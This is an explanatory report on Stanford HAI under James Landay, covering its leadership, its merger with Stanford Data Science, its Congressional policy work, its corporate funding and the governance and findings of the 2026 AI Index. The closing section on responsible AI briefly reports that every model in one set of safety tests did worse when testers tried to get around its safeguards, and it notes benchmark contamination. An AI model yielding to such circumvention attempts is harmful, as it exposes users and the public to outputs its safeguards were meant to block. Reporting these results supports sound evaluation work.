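# James Landay and Stanford HAI: Leadership, Policy Work, the AI Index and Views on AI Risk

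## How the leadership of HAI passed to James Landay, 2019–2026

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) does research, education and policy work on artificial intelligence. Four Stanford academics founded it in 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026): Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who helped create ImageNet, the labeled image database that many credit with setting off modern deep learning; John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former provost of the university; Christopher Manning, a professor of linguistics and computer science; and James Landay, who studies how people use computers. Li and Etchemendy ran the institute together at first. Landay has been its only director since early 2026.

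Much of HAI's work is funding Stanford researchers. Landay said in McKinsey's podcast interview *The case for human-centered AI* that the only test for a grant is whether the project brings together people from different schools or departments. The grants had passed $40 million by August 2024, according to Stanford HAI's profile *James Landay* (2024), and had reached $60 million by May 2026. HAI also runs courses for executives and officials, including a Congressional Boot Camp on AI, and publishes the AI Index, an annual report of data on the field. The university's directory, *Stanford Profiles*, lists HAI under the vice provost and dean of research rather than under any of the seven schools.

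### Landay and the case against "AI for good"

Landay came to AI from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines and how to design them for people. At Carnegie Mellon University, where he finished his doctorate in 1996, he built a design tool called SILK (Sketching Interfaces Like Krazy). Designers could sketch a rough screen on an electronic tablet and then operate the buttons and scroll bars they had drawn. Research at the time had found that people became less inventive once they moved their designs onto a computer. Landay thought this was because a polished screen draws attention to fonts and alignment and away from the idea. Stanford HAI, his own institute, counts his tools of the 1990s as forerunners of Figma and Canva. Landay told McKinsey that in 1995 he had expected the necessary technology to take five years, and that it took 20 to 30.

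UbiFit followed in the next decade, when he was a professor at the University of Washington. It was a pager-sized device that tracked exercise and displayed a garden on the wearer's phone screen. Flowers grew as the wearer exercised, and butterflies appeared when the wearer met a goal, such as the week's exercise. Phones did not yet have GPS, so the systems Landay's group built in those years located people by nearby Wi-Fi access points and used machine learning to guess whether they were running, cycling or climbing stairs. He joined Stanford in 2014. In 2024 SIGCHI, the human-computer interaction group of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave him its Lifetime Research Award. He does not invent AI algorithms and told McKinsey that he is not a technical expert in AI, though by his estimate he has used it in 75 to 80 percent of the systems he has built.

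Landay insisted on the words "human-centered" in the institute's name when it was founded, borrowing the term from his own field. He then found that colleagues meant quite different things by it. At first he thought the looseness might be useful, but he later decided that HAI would do better with an agreed meaning. He has argued for one since at least January 2023 in a talk that he keeps revising, first as *“AI for Good” Isn’t Good Enough* (Landay, 2023).

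Landay objects to calling projects good because of their subject. A team can choose health or education with good intentions and still build something that fails in use, or that works but solves the wrong problem. He proposes a design process with three levels, and the abstract of the 2024 version, Stanford HAI's *“AI For Good” Isn’t Good Enough*, pairs each level with a method. In user-centered design, the team studies the needs and abilities of the people who will operate the system and improves it through repeated testing with them. Community-centered design involves other people the system will affect, starting early in the project. In society-centered design, the team forecasts wider effects throughout the project and tries to reduce the harmful ones.

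In the slides for *“AI for Good” Isn’t Good Enough*, Landay (2024) uses self-driving cars as the example. The user is the driver. The community is everyone who shares the street with the car: pedestrians, cyclists and the drivers of other cars, automated or not. At the level of society, Landay considers a whole city or region and asks, "build better public transit instead?" A car that passes every test with its driver may still leave a cyclist unsure whether it will yield, and cars that satisfied both could still fill the city with traffic. Considering society can therefore lead designers to drop a project that they took for granted when they considered only the user.

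The method also looks weakest here. A carmaker's design team has little reason to conclude that its city needs buses, and Landay gives no procedure in the talk for settling a conflict between the levels. He does give advice on timing and on who should take part. He told McKinsey that companies tend to have a responsible-AI group check a product shortly before release, when the pressure to ship is strong and the group lacks the standing to stop it. He would put social scientists, humanists and ethicists on the original team. As evidence, he cites computer vision systems that failed to recognize Black women. The faults were not very hard to fix, but the companies found them only after release and public embarrassment. This example supports early testing with a wider range of people, but it has less to do with forecasting effects on a city, which is much harder. Landay seems aware of the gap.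 In a May 2025 talk in the United Arab Emirates, covered in MBZUAI's *Reimagining AI design for a more human-centered future* (2025), he called these "the really early days" of finding the right processes and suggested that designers start with the community just beyond their users.

### From vice director to Denning Director

Landay was vice director of HAI while he worked this out, and he still used that title in his course slides of December 6, 2023, *“AI for Good” Isn’t Good Enough* (Landay, 2023). On February 13, 2024, his slides for the public talk had "Co-Director HAI" under his name. Sixteen days later, HAI announced his award in *James Landay Recognized for ACM SIGCHI Lifetime Research Award* (Stanford HAI, 2024), which called him vice director and added that he led all the institute's research efforts. Either the promotion was still under way or HAI's staff had not yet started using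 his new title. By August 12, the institute was calling him its "newly appointed co-director".

Landay's post was, at least on paper, temporary for a time. A February 2025 copy of Stanford HAI's *Leadership* lists three co-directors: Etchemendy; Li, with a note that she was on leave from her professorship; and Landay, as "Denning Co-Director (Acting)". (Denning Director is the named title of HAI's head, and "Denning Co-Director" was the form used while several people shared the post.) Yet in a January 2025 release on Business Wire, HAI had presented all three as co-founders and co-directors, without describing any of them as "acting". Most likely, Landay stepped up to cover for Li and then stayed, but HAI did not give that reason in its published notices, and Li kept her own title throughout.

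Landay was still co-director on November 19, 2025, according to his course slides, *“AI for Good” Isn’t Good Enough* (Landay, 2025). Stanford HAI (2026) also listed him as co-director when it announced an agreement with the Swiss National AI Institute on January 22, 2026, as did a note on its site the next day. A March 10, 2026 copy of his official biography, Stanford HAI's *James Landay*, lists him as Denning Director. He therefore very likely became sole director between January 23 and March 10, 2026.

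The later of those two dates is more certain, because university staff often leave an old title up but rarely post a new one early. In July 2026, a Stanford teaching program's page on him, Stanford University's *James Landay*, had "Denning Director" at the top but still had "Co-Director" in the text below. The January label could in principle be out of date too, though HAI wrote the Swiss announcement from scratch that week.

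The dates also explain why HAI described Landay's position in two different ways on May 4, 2026. Its news release said he was "continuing as Denning Director", while an interview published alongside it, Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026), called him the "newly appointed director" of the new institute. Both descriptions are accurate, because he had been sole director for at least seven weeks and the institute he directed had just become a different one.

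### The merger with Stanford Data Science

The occasion on May 4 was HAI's merger with Stanford Data Science, a separate university initiative that supported data-driven research across the campus. Emmanuel Candès, a mathematician and statistician, had launched and led the initiative, and Guido Imbens, an economist and Nobel laureate, took over on April 1, 2025 (Stanford University, *Guido W. Imbens named director of Stanford Data Science*, 2025). Imbens then led the transition team with Landay and Li, and returned to teaching and research early in 2026. By December 2025 the leaders of both organizations were writing together, and Imbens, Landay, Li and Etchemendy were among the co-authors of a submission to the White House science office that asked the government to back "team science". Landay's promotion came in the same few months and looks like part of the reorganization, although Stanford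 did not present it that way.

HAI and Stanford Data Science merged under HAI's name. HAI had given out $60 million in grants since 2019, and it brought a network of more than 400 scholars and a program for corporate affiliates. Stanford Data Science brought fellowships for young researchers, research centers in fields from astrophysics to neuroscience, and Marlowe, a computing cluster that cost $30 million according to Stanford University's *Human-Centered AI at Stanford*.

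Landay's argument for merging was mostly about scale. Research on health care delivery or on how the cosmos formed needs large, often sensitive datasets and the means to run machine learning on them. He told Stanford HAI that no single discipline could manage this. He wants teams of 20 to 30 people instead of the traditional laboratory of five, with professional engineers, data scientists, designers and program managers working alongside professors and students. He also thought there was much less time left to shape AI for the public good than the founders had expected. He promised to make code, data, models and courses open, and he regards this openness as what distinguishes a university from the leading AI companies.

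In 2024 HAI's stated mission was "to advance AI research, education, policy and practice to improve the human condition". The new one is "to advance humanity through discovery, technological innovation, educational transformation, and societal impact", with AI and data science as the means. It omits the word "policy" and puts "discovery" first. HAI still has a policy program and included governance frameworks among the things it hopes to influence, so the change of wording is weak evidence of a change in priorities. But the new order does match what Stanford Data Science mainly brought to the merger, capacity for scientific research.

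The merger also changed the earlier leaders' roles. Li became Special Advisor on AI to Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, a university-wide post. She also became co-chair of HAI's advisory council and kept the titles of founding director and senior fellow. Her co-chair is John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who is also a special advisor to the institute. Candès became an associate director in charge of computing resources. Etchemendy, co-director since the founding, continued as a senior fellow and advisor.

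### Who decides what

Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* listed two people under leadership in November 2026: Landay, the faculty head, and Russell Wald, the executive director. Wald holds the senior staff post and came to it through policy work. George Mason University's *Russell Wald* lists him as handling government relations for the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford, from 2016 to 2020. He then became HAI's first director of policy and later its managing director for policy and society. Stanford HAI (2023) named him deputy director in November 2023. Milken Institute's *Russell Wald* still gave that title in 2024, and he was executive director by February 2025. The exact date of that promotion is missing, as it is for Landay's last promotion.

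According to *Russell Wald*, a speaker's biography from the Singapore FinTech Festival, Wald oversees research, education, finance, administration, communications, industry programs and the policy hub, and helps the faculty leaders shape strategy. These duties appear to cover nearly all of the institute's daily work, and they overlap with Landay's old job as co-director, in which he oversaw the research grants. HAI has not specified where Wald's job ends and Landay's begins, though the natural division would be for Landay to choose the direction and Wald to run the organization.

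Below them are the faculty associate directors, who numbered twelve in November 2026. They are professors with other jobs who give HAI part of their time. In 2023, HAI appointed three of them for three years to help manage strategy, lead events, and answer journalists and policymakers. The law professor Daniel Ho and the political philosopher Rob Reich both left the group in 2023 and had rejoined by 2026. Candès is the only associate director who was given a specific area of responsibility in the merger announcement.

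The advisory council is outside this line of management. Hennessy told Stanford HAI that the council offers an outside perspective and helps find and secure resources. He did not describe it as having a vote on what HAI does. Li no longer runs the institute, but she co-chairs the council and the university president listens to her advice on AI, so she may have more influence than her formal position suggests.

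Stanford did not say in its announcements who chose Landay, how long his term is, or whether it considered other candidates. The institute's place in the university directory suggests that Landay reports to David Studdert, the vice provost and dean of research, but neither of the May announcements describes a reporting line. HAI also did not explain in them who makes the final decision on a grant, now that the director, the executive director and an associate director for computing each have a role in it.

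## The policy staff and their work with Washington

Elena Cryst runs the policy program that Russell Wald used to lead. She has been director of policy and society since at least December 2024, and her staff page, Stanford HAI's *Elena Cryst*, still listed that title in November 2026. She previously held director posts at two other Stanford institutes, one for economic policy and one for international studies. Caroline Meinhardt, the policy research manager, used to advise clients on China's regulation of new technology. Drew Spence, who runs the courses for policymakers and the student fellowships, previously worked on Vice President Kamala Harris's legislative affairs team. All three held these posts in August 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

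Daniel Zhang managed the AI Index and was lead author of its 2021 and 2022 reports, then led policy research, outreach and education. He is now chief of staff for the whole institute, according to Stanford HAI's *Daniel Zhang*, though he still writes policy papers.

HAI also appoints policy fellows. Its annual report for 2024–25 listed five: Jennifer King, who works on privacy; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who works on international policy; Riana Pfefferkorn; Jason Elliott; and Rohini Kosoglu. Kosoglu had been Harris's chief of staff in the Senate and then her domestic policy adviser in the White House. When she joined in July 2023, she told Stanford HAI (2023) that she would be "a conduit between the two coasts" and would help the institute choose among the many requests it was getting. She was also a venture partner at Fusion Fund, which invests in young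 technology and health care companies. King was still a fellow in October 2026, but Kosoglu's position after the 2024–25 report is unclear.

### The Congressional Boot Camp

HAI's main program for Congress is a three-day course at Stanford each August for senior congressional staff. The political scientist Amy Zegart, the cybersecurity scholar Herb Lin and Wald founded Stanford's first boot camp for Congress in 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The early camps covered cybersecurity, and the 2022 camp was the first devoted to AI alone.

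About 130 congressional staffers have attended the boot camp in five years. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) takes its counts from House and Senate travel disclosures, and they differ slightly from HAI's own.

| Year | HAI's count | LegiStorm's count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26 | 24 |
| 2023 | 28 | 32 |
| 2024 | – | 27 |
| 2025 | 25 | – |
| 2026 | 24 (biographies in the program) | – |

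Applications to the boot camp rose 40 percent in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dozens of congressional staffers descend on Stanford for AI boot camp*, but HAI added only a few places. HAI has kept the number of staffers from each party close to even. LegiStorm counted 13 Republican and 13 Democratic staffers in 2024. The 2026 program listed 11 people from Democratic members' offices, eight from Republican members' offices, two from Republican policy groups and three from committees.

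A few of the 2026 participants had a direct role in AI law. Will Burns, who works for Representative Jay Obernolte, was helping to write bills for a national AI framework that would override state laws. Joel Burke ran the AI portfolio for Senator Mike Rounds, and Clint Trocchio was chief clerk of the Senate Appropriations Committee. Others covered energy or health and had less to do with AI.

The course has changed since 2022. That year's sessions included disinformation and deepfakes, climate, and the arts, and the main dinner was about democracy and "digital authoritarianism". In 2026 HAI planned no session devoted to any of these. It added chips, energy supply, robotics and AI agents, and the main dinner became "The New American Industrial Era", with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, among the speakers. Health care, education, data and safety appeared in both years.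 The shift partly reflects changes in the field, since few people in 2022 were asking how to supply AI's electricity. It also reflects changes in Washington, where competition with China and American industry had become easier subjects to agree on. Landay had the opening lecture in 2026, on his argument that AI for good is not enough.

In some years the boot camp has included an exercise for staffers, such as a three-hour simulated meeting of the National Security Council in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *2025 Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

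Stanford pays for the trip. In a travel form filed with the U.S. House Clerk (2023), Wald certified on the university's behalf that one participant's trip cost about $1,618: $515.99 for an economy flight, $117.90 for ground transport, $735 for three hotel nights and $249 for meals. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation covered most of the cost of the 2023 camp, according to Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, a weak source because it is a machine-written summary of a press report.

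In VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI*, Wald said the camp does not tell staffers what to do. That seems fair for most of the program, where staffers have heard from both investors and critics of the industry. The one clear exception is the 2026 welcome letter, in which Landay, Li and Wald wrote that lasting American leadership in AI "requires sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem". Many people outside universities agree, but the statement is also a request for money for institutions like theirs.

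Other universities also offer such training. Johns Hopkins University met with about 50 staffers in Washington in July 2024, and Princeton held similar sessions that spring, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024).

### Briefings, testimony and students

The policy team's other work is less visible. In 2021–22 the team took Stanford professors to Washington to brief the White House science office, the National Security Council, the CIA and others, according to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2022). They also briefed congressional offices, including those of Rounds, Obernolte and Representative Ted Lieu. All three offices sent someone to the boot camp in 2026, so HAI has kept up at least some of these contacts for years.

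Faculty, more than staff, give testimony. Daniel Ho, the law professor, testified on the government's use of AI before the Senate homeland security committee in May 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy*, and Li has testified in both chambers. Some professors also take temporary government posts. Ho advised the Department of Labor on responsible AI, and Rob Reich spent 2024–25 as senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body then responsible for testing advanced models. The institute's head, Elizabeth Kelly, and officials from its British counterpart spoke in April 2024 at a conference that HAI ran with the Hoover Institution (2024).

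HAI's staff and professors usually write policy papers together. In 2024–25 they produced nine policy briefs, two issue briefs, two white papers and four replies to federal requests for comment. In one reply, in March 2025, they urged the White House to support open scientific research and evidence-based rules in its AI Action Plan. In October 2026 Meinhardt and 15 co-authors, including several medical professors, advised the Food and Drug Administration on regulating medical devices that use generative AI.

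HAI also pays for graduate students to spend a summer in Washington. It placed eight there in the summer covered by its 2024–25 annual report. They worked in Congress and at think tanks from the Brookings Institution to the conservative American Enterprise Institute. Alberto Tono drafted bills for Senator Todd Young, and Clara Yi looked for ways the Senate Appropriations Committee could use AI in its work. These placements may give HAI more influence than a policy brief does, because a student in a senator's office helps write legislation.

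### The National AI Research Resource

HAI combined these methods in its longest campaign, for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan for the federal government to give academic researchers computing power and data they cannot afford. In a defense bill that became law in January 2021, Congress ordered a task force to design it. Wald co-wrote a report that year, *Building a National AI Research Resource*, and later a law journal article on the same idea under the name "National Research Cloud". Li served on the task force in 2021–22. Over the same period, HAI's policy team held two events with Washington groups to promote the plan and, in its words, to "combat false narratives", which it did not specify.

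The task force could only make recommendations. A separate bill, the CREATE AI Act, was meant to set up the resource permanently. HAI invited one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Anna Eshoo, to give a keynote at Stanford in October 2023. The National Science Foundation started a pilot of the resource in January 2024.

HAI's claims go beyond this record. Landay said in The Stanford Daily's *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* (2024) that HAI was a driving force behind a bill to create NAIRR, and the newspaper counted the bill's passage among the institute's successes. But the law Congress had passed created the task force, not NAIRR itself, and a month later HAI's own staff still described the CREATE AI Act as a bill. HAI also says it "led efforts" for NAIRR with other universities and lawmakers. It clearly helped design the plan and argued for it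 over several years, and Li's seat on the task force gave it a formal part in the work. Its effect on the votes in Congress is much harder to judge, and HAI offers no evidence on that.

In November 2026 HAI's policy page still described what NAIRR "would provide", which suggests that the full resource did not yet exist. This is weak evidence, because the page also still called Li co-director and so may have been out of date.

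HAI describes its dealings with Congress as education and engagement. Supporting a named bill is advocacy in the ordinary sense, but whether it is legally lobbying depends on what the staff ask of officials and how much time they spend on it. HAI does not say in its annual reports whether any of its staff are registered lobbyists, or whether it leaves that work to Stanford's government-relations office.

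### Two briefs from the policy team

*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for public money. Wald, Cryst, Zhang, Meinhardt and Li were co-authors. The paper starts from the fact that universities led the field until about 2014 and then fell behind. In 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine learning models and universities produced 15. Princeton announced plans to buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips in the same week that Meta announced plans to buy 350,000. Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from about half in 2011.

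Klyman and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Governments should spend much more on academic AI research, with a properly funded NAIRR and shared computing centers like Switzerland's, which has more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent.
- Universities should adopt "team science", with large groups from several disciplines and tenure rules that reward shared work.
- Governments should back new research institutions, on the model of the national laboratories, to build a "public option" for safe AI.

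The chip numbers support the point well, but the spending comparison is weaker. Klyman and colleagues compare $340 billion of AI investment by industry in 2021 with $1.5 billion from US agencies for academic AI research, a ratio of more than 225 to 1. The first figure covers every kind of AI business worldwide, while the second covers only one country's grants to universities. The gap is real and very large, but this ratio does not measure it. The pay comparison has a similar fault because it compares an average professor's salary with total compensation at companies such as Meta.

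More money also might not close the gap. Klyman and colleagues acknowledge that the $32 billion a year a national commission had proposed for civilian AI research would still be under a tenth of the industry figure. The better argument is probably that someone independent of the companies should understand these systems well enough to test them and advise on them. That takes far less computing power than matching Meta. The advice on team science had a more immediate result at Stanford, where Landay used much the same reasoning for the merger with Stanford Data Science.

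In July 2026 Zhang, Wald, Li and six colleagues published a second brief, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*. World models are AI systems that learn how a physical or virtual environment behaves to predict what will happen in it. HAI presents the brief as the first governance agenda for the technology. Li is also chief executive of World Labs, which she co-founded to build spatial intelligence, so she helped to propose rules for her own industry. She may well know more about the technology than any of her co-authors, but policymakers should read the brief with her company in mind.

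### Corporate money and the rules on it

Questions about HAI's independence arose soon after it was founded. In Stanford HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (2019), John Etchemendy wrote that HAI would raise money from federal grants, foundations, individuals, corporate gifts and corporate research grants so that it would not depend on any one source. He said no outside body would set its research agenda or decide what it published, and HAI alone would decide on hiring, events and policy recommendations. He also wrote that HAI had to represent the views of companies fairly, along with those of their critics, because companies would have the most influence on AI's effects.

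The terms HAI offered to companies fit awkwardly with this. In a brochure for corporate members, Stanford HAI (2022) offered "research tokens" worth $85,000 each, which a company could spend on Stanford projects that matched its "priorities and corporate agendas". Members could also engage with HAI's policy team and learn from it about AI policy. According to The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies*, Stanford's rules for all such programs require researchers to publish their results openly and leave them free to choose their topics and methods. These rules protect individual projects but do less to limit companies' influence on which projects are chosen, because a professor whose subject interests a company has a source of funds that a colleague lacks.

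The boot camp has drawn the most direct criticism. In a 2023 press report, excerpted in the blog post *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023), a reporter called the camp "inextricably tied to industry". The reporter pointed to Li's earlier roles at Google Cloud and on Twitter's board, to speakers from Google, Meta and Anthropic, and to the donor Reid Hoffman, whose start-up had just released a chatbot. HAI's leaders replied that the camp did not promote a particular policy, and Wald said that his division took no corporate funding.

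Wald's answer deals with who pays, but the complaint was also about who speaks, and the 2026 program gives critics more grounds for that complaint. Besides Huang, the speakers included people from Google DeepMind and from two venture capital firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Conviction. John Hennessy, who co-chairs HAI's advisory council and chairs Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave one of the closing talks. Nvidia sells the chips that HAI wants the government to help universities buy. None of this shows that a company changed what HAI taught or recommended, and staffers who will write AI law have good reason to hear from the people building the technology. The program also included Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold AI developers accountable, and Reich, who has written a book on where big technology companies went wrong, but the companies had more prominent places.

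The separation inside HAI is also weaker than Wald's remark suggests. In 2026 one manager, Vanessa Parli, was responsible for industry research partnerships, policy engagement and the AI Index. HAI's income in 2024–25 was $36.2 million, of which $30.3 million was "gifts and other income". HAI did not break that sum down by companies, foundations and individuals, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from firms with a stake in the policies its staff write about.

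## Who governs the AI Index

The AI Index began in 2017, two years before HAI opened, as part of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford-based project to follow the effects of AI over a century. The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), came out on April 13. Its nine chapters cover subjects from chips and patents to medicine and public opinion. The Index team does some research of its own, such as classifying patents and estimating the emissions from training AI models. But most of the figures come from other sources, and the team's main job is to select them, make them comparable and explain them.

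### Chairs, editors and staff

A Steering Committee of academics and industry figures leads the Index, and a small staff at Stanford compiles and writes it. The 2026 report lists two staff members: Sha Sajadieh, the lead and editor-in-chief, and Loredana Fattorini, the research manager. Three affiliated researchers and two Stanford students worked with them. The team used ChatGPT and Claude to help polish the drafts, although the report also ranks the models behind both.

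Nestor Maslej took over after Daniel Zhang's two editions. Rise of AI's conference biography, *Nestor Maslej*, lists him as research manager and editor-in-chief, and he was still an affiliated researcher in 2026. Sha Sajadieh had spent nearly a decade in product jobs at companies such as Google and Netflix, according to Stanford HAI's *Sha Sajadieh*, and manages the report's direction "alongside" the committee. HAI does not explain who decides if the editor and the committee disagree.

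Jack Clark was a founding member of the Index in 2017 and co-chair from 2019 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index*. He co-founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021, so a founder of a leading developer helped run the Index for about three years. Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist at the nonprofit research institute SRI International, was also co-chair and stayed on after Clark stepped down. Yolanda Gil, of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), was at first chair-elect. By July 2025 she was co-chair with Perrault, according to ISI's *You are invited* (2025). They both signed the 2026 report.

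HAI has since changed the list again. Perrault is no longer on it, Clark is an emeritus member, and Gil's new co-chair is Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce Research and an adjunct at Stanford. HAI also calls Savarese "Chair-Elect", a title Gil once had, so he will probably lead the Index next.

### The committee of 2026

On January 20, 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) announced six new committee members: Russ Altman, Carla Brodley, Virginia Dignum, Vipin Kumar, Elham Tabassi and Dan Weld. All six came from universities or nonprofit research organizations. Tabassi had also been chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that writes technical standards. John Etchemendy and the computer scientist Katrina Ligett left. These changes increased the committee from 14 members to the 18 named in the April report.

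| Posts listed in the 2026 report | Members |
|---|---|
| Stanford only (5) | Russ Altman, Erik Brynjolfsson, James Landay, Vanessa Parli, Russell Wald |
| Company, but not Stanford (3) | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase), James Manyika (Google) |
| Stanford and a company (2) | Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce), Yoav Shoham (AI21 Labs) |
| Neither (8) | Carla Brodley, Virginia Dignum, Yolanda Gil, Vipin Kumar, Raymond Perrault, Elham Tabassi, Toby Walsh, Dan Weld |

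Seven of the 18 members therefore had a Stanford post and five had a company post, with two people in both groups. The January changes reduced both groups' shares. Before the changes, Stanford had seven of the 14 seats and companies had five, assuming the continuing members had not changed jobs.

These numbers understate HAI's representation. Landay, Wald and Parli are among the institute's managers, and Altman and Brynjolfsson are associate directors. Gil and Perrault were affiliate fellows, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, and Manyika sits on the advisory council.

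The chapter credits partly show what the company members did. Clark and Lyons are listed as authors on the whole report but not as contributors to any chapter. Manyika contributed to the chapters on the economy and science, but not to the one that compares AI models. Niebles and Shoham contributed to that chapter, and both of their companies develop models. Landay contributed to the chapters on research and education, and Wald to those on policy and public opinion.

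HAI's website gives less information about these jobs than the report does. Its people page describes Niebles and Shoham only by their Stanford titles and Lyons as the founding head of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. It doesn't mention Salesforce, AI21 Labs or JPMorgan Chase. This may be carelessness, but the omission is odd on a page about who runs an independent project.

### How independent it is

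HAI calls the Index "an independent initiative" at the institute and the 2026 report an "independently sourced" picture of AI, but defines neither phrase. The Index is not independent of HAI. HAI employs the staff, HAI's two top officials sit on the committee, and HAI's annual report lists the Index among the public resources the institute had created (Stanford HAI, 2025).

Whether the Index is independent of AI companies matters more and is harder to judge. HAI gives no conflict-of-interest rule on its web pages about the Index or in the report's account of its committee, staff and contributors. An outsider cannot tell whether the committee discusses how to rank models or, if it does, whether a member from Google would leave the room when it discussed Google's.

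HAI displays the logos of the Index's "supporting partners" but does not say how much money each one gave. Secondary web pages list Google, OpenAI, the National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, Quid and Infosys, but these lists are weak evidence of who paid for the 2026 edition.

HAI is much more open about data. In the 2026 report it named seven suppliers and the people who worked on the figures at each:

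- Epoch AI, a research group, on models and chips
- GitHub on open-source software
- LinkedIn on workers' skills and moves
- Lightcast on job advertisements
- Quid on investment
- Zeki on the careers of leading AI researchers
- McKinsey on the use of AI in business

Microsoft owns GitHub and LinkedIn, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. One of the report's best-known figures, that 88 percent of organizations use AI, comes from McKinsey's online survey of 1,993 people in mid-2025. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, worked with the team on the science chapter.

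Influence from AI companies is more likely to affect what the Index measures and puts first than to lead someone to falsify a number. It can shape those priorities without anyone asking for a favor. People who work at AI companies will tend to think that what their companies measure is important, and a staff of two has little time to build alternatives.

There are still good reasons to include industry. Only developers know how much computing power they used, and no university could collect LinkedIn's employment records. People who build models also tend to know when a test has stopped being useful. The 2026 edition was often unflattering to the companies. It reported that developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they disclose, had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. It also repeated the charge, which Meta disputed, that Meta had used special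 variants of Llama 4 to improve its place on a public leaderboard. The team publishes its raw data, so others can check at least the later steps of its work.

The committee's membership therefore seems a smaller problem than the Index's dependence on numbers that companies produce. In the chapter on technical performance, the team says it assumes companies report accurate scores, but warns that some models have done worse in outside tests than their developers claimed.

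### The emissions of Grok 4

One of the headline findings of 2026 was that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced an estimated 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. The team calculated this with a published emissions calculator, which in essence multiplies four numbers:

emissions = number of chips × hours of training × power per chip × carbon per unit of electricity

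For the first two, the team relied on Epoch AI's database or a developer's technical paper. For the other two, it made some rough substitutions. It substituted the older A100 for newer chips such as Nvidia's H100. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts and the H100 at up to 700, so with the same number of chips and hours, this substitution alone would lower an estimate by more than 40 percent. The team also chose the electricity grid based on where the developer's staff were located. This could easily give the wrong carbon figure for xAI, which had offices in California but did much of its training in Memphis, Tennessee, where it also ran gas turbines. The calculation leaves out the manufacture of the chips, idle equipment and all use of the model after training.

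The result is still useful as a rough guide. The same method gave 597 tons for the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and 8,930 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and errors in the method are unlikely to explain gaps that large. But a five-digit figure looks far more exact than it is, and "tens of thousands of tons" would have been a fairer headline. The team's comparison does not help much either. The team notes only that Grok 4's total is more than the 63 tons an average car emits in its lifetime, when it is more than 1,100 times as much.

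### SWE-bench Verified

The first of the report's 15 main findings is that AI capability is accelerating. Part of the evidence is performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model is given a codebase and a description of a real software problem and must write a working fix. According to this summary, performance rose in a year from 60 percent to "near 100%" of the human baseline.

Later in the same report, the best score is 76.8 percent, by Claude 4.5 Opus in February 2026. A reader could easily take the earlier figure to mean that models now solve nearly all the problems. The two figures differ because the team divides the best model's score by a human score to put different tests on one chart. If people solved 80 percent of the problems, for example, a model that solved 76.8 percent would appear at 96 percent. The summary mentions the human baseline, but the chapter text at one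 point gives only "close to 100%".

More seriously, OpenAI, which had helped create this version of the benchmark, said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI recounted in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The Index team did not mention OpenAI's statement in its passage on the benchmark or cite it in the chapter's list of works. The team had time to do so, since it was still collecting data for other parts of the report in March.

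The omission is surprising because the chapter openly covers other problems with benchmarks, including leaked test questions, scores that outsiders cannot reproduce, and a Stanford study that estimated the share of invalid questions in nine tests at between 2 and 42 percent. The sentence on SWE-bench that most readers would see includes no such caveats.

There is no sign that a company influenced the choice. The 76.8 percent comes from a public leaderboard that ran every model in the same setup, which is better evidence than a company's announcement. The broader finding was right, and the chapter has stronger evidence for it than this score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether AI agents can do practical computing jobs such as compiling code and setting up servers, the best score rose from 20 percent to 77.3 percent in about a year.

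### Responsible AI, and the Index in policy debates

The team's main conclusion on responsible AI is that safety work is falling behind capability. It cites 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. The count comes from the AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports of cases where AI caused harm or nearly did. The team notes that the database favors English-language news and prominent cases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a second source, which automatically gathers news reports in several languages and recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

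Both counts rose sharply, so the increase in reported incidents is probably real. The counts don't show whether each use of AI became more dangerous, because many more people were using it and more journalists were writing about it. According to the same chapter, almost all leading developers published results on capability tests, but few consistently published results on safety or fairness tests. Every model in one set of safety tests did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards. The team also cites studies in which training a model to improve on one measure, such as safety, made it worse on another, such as accuracy.

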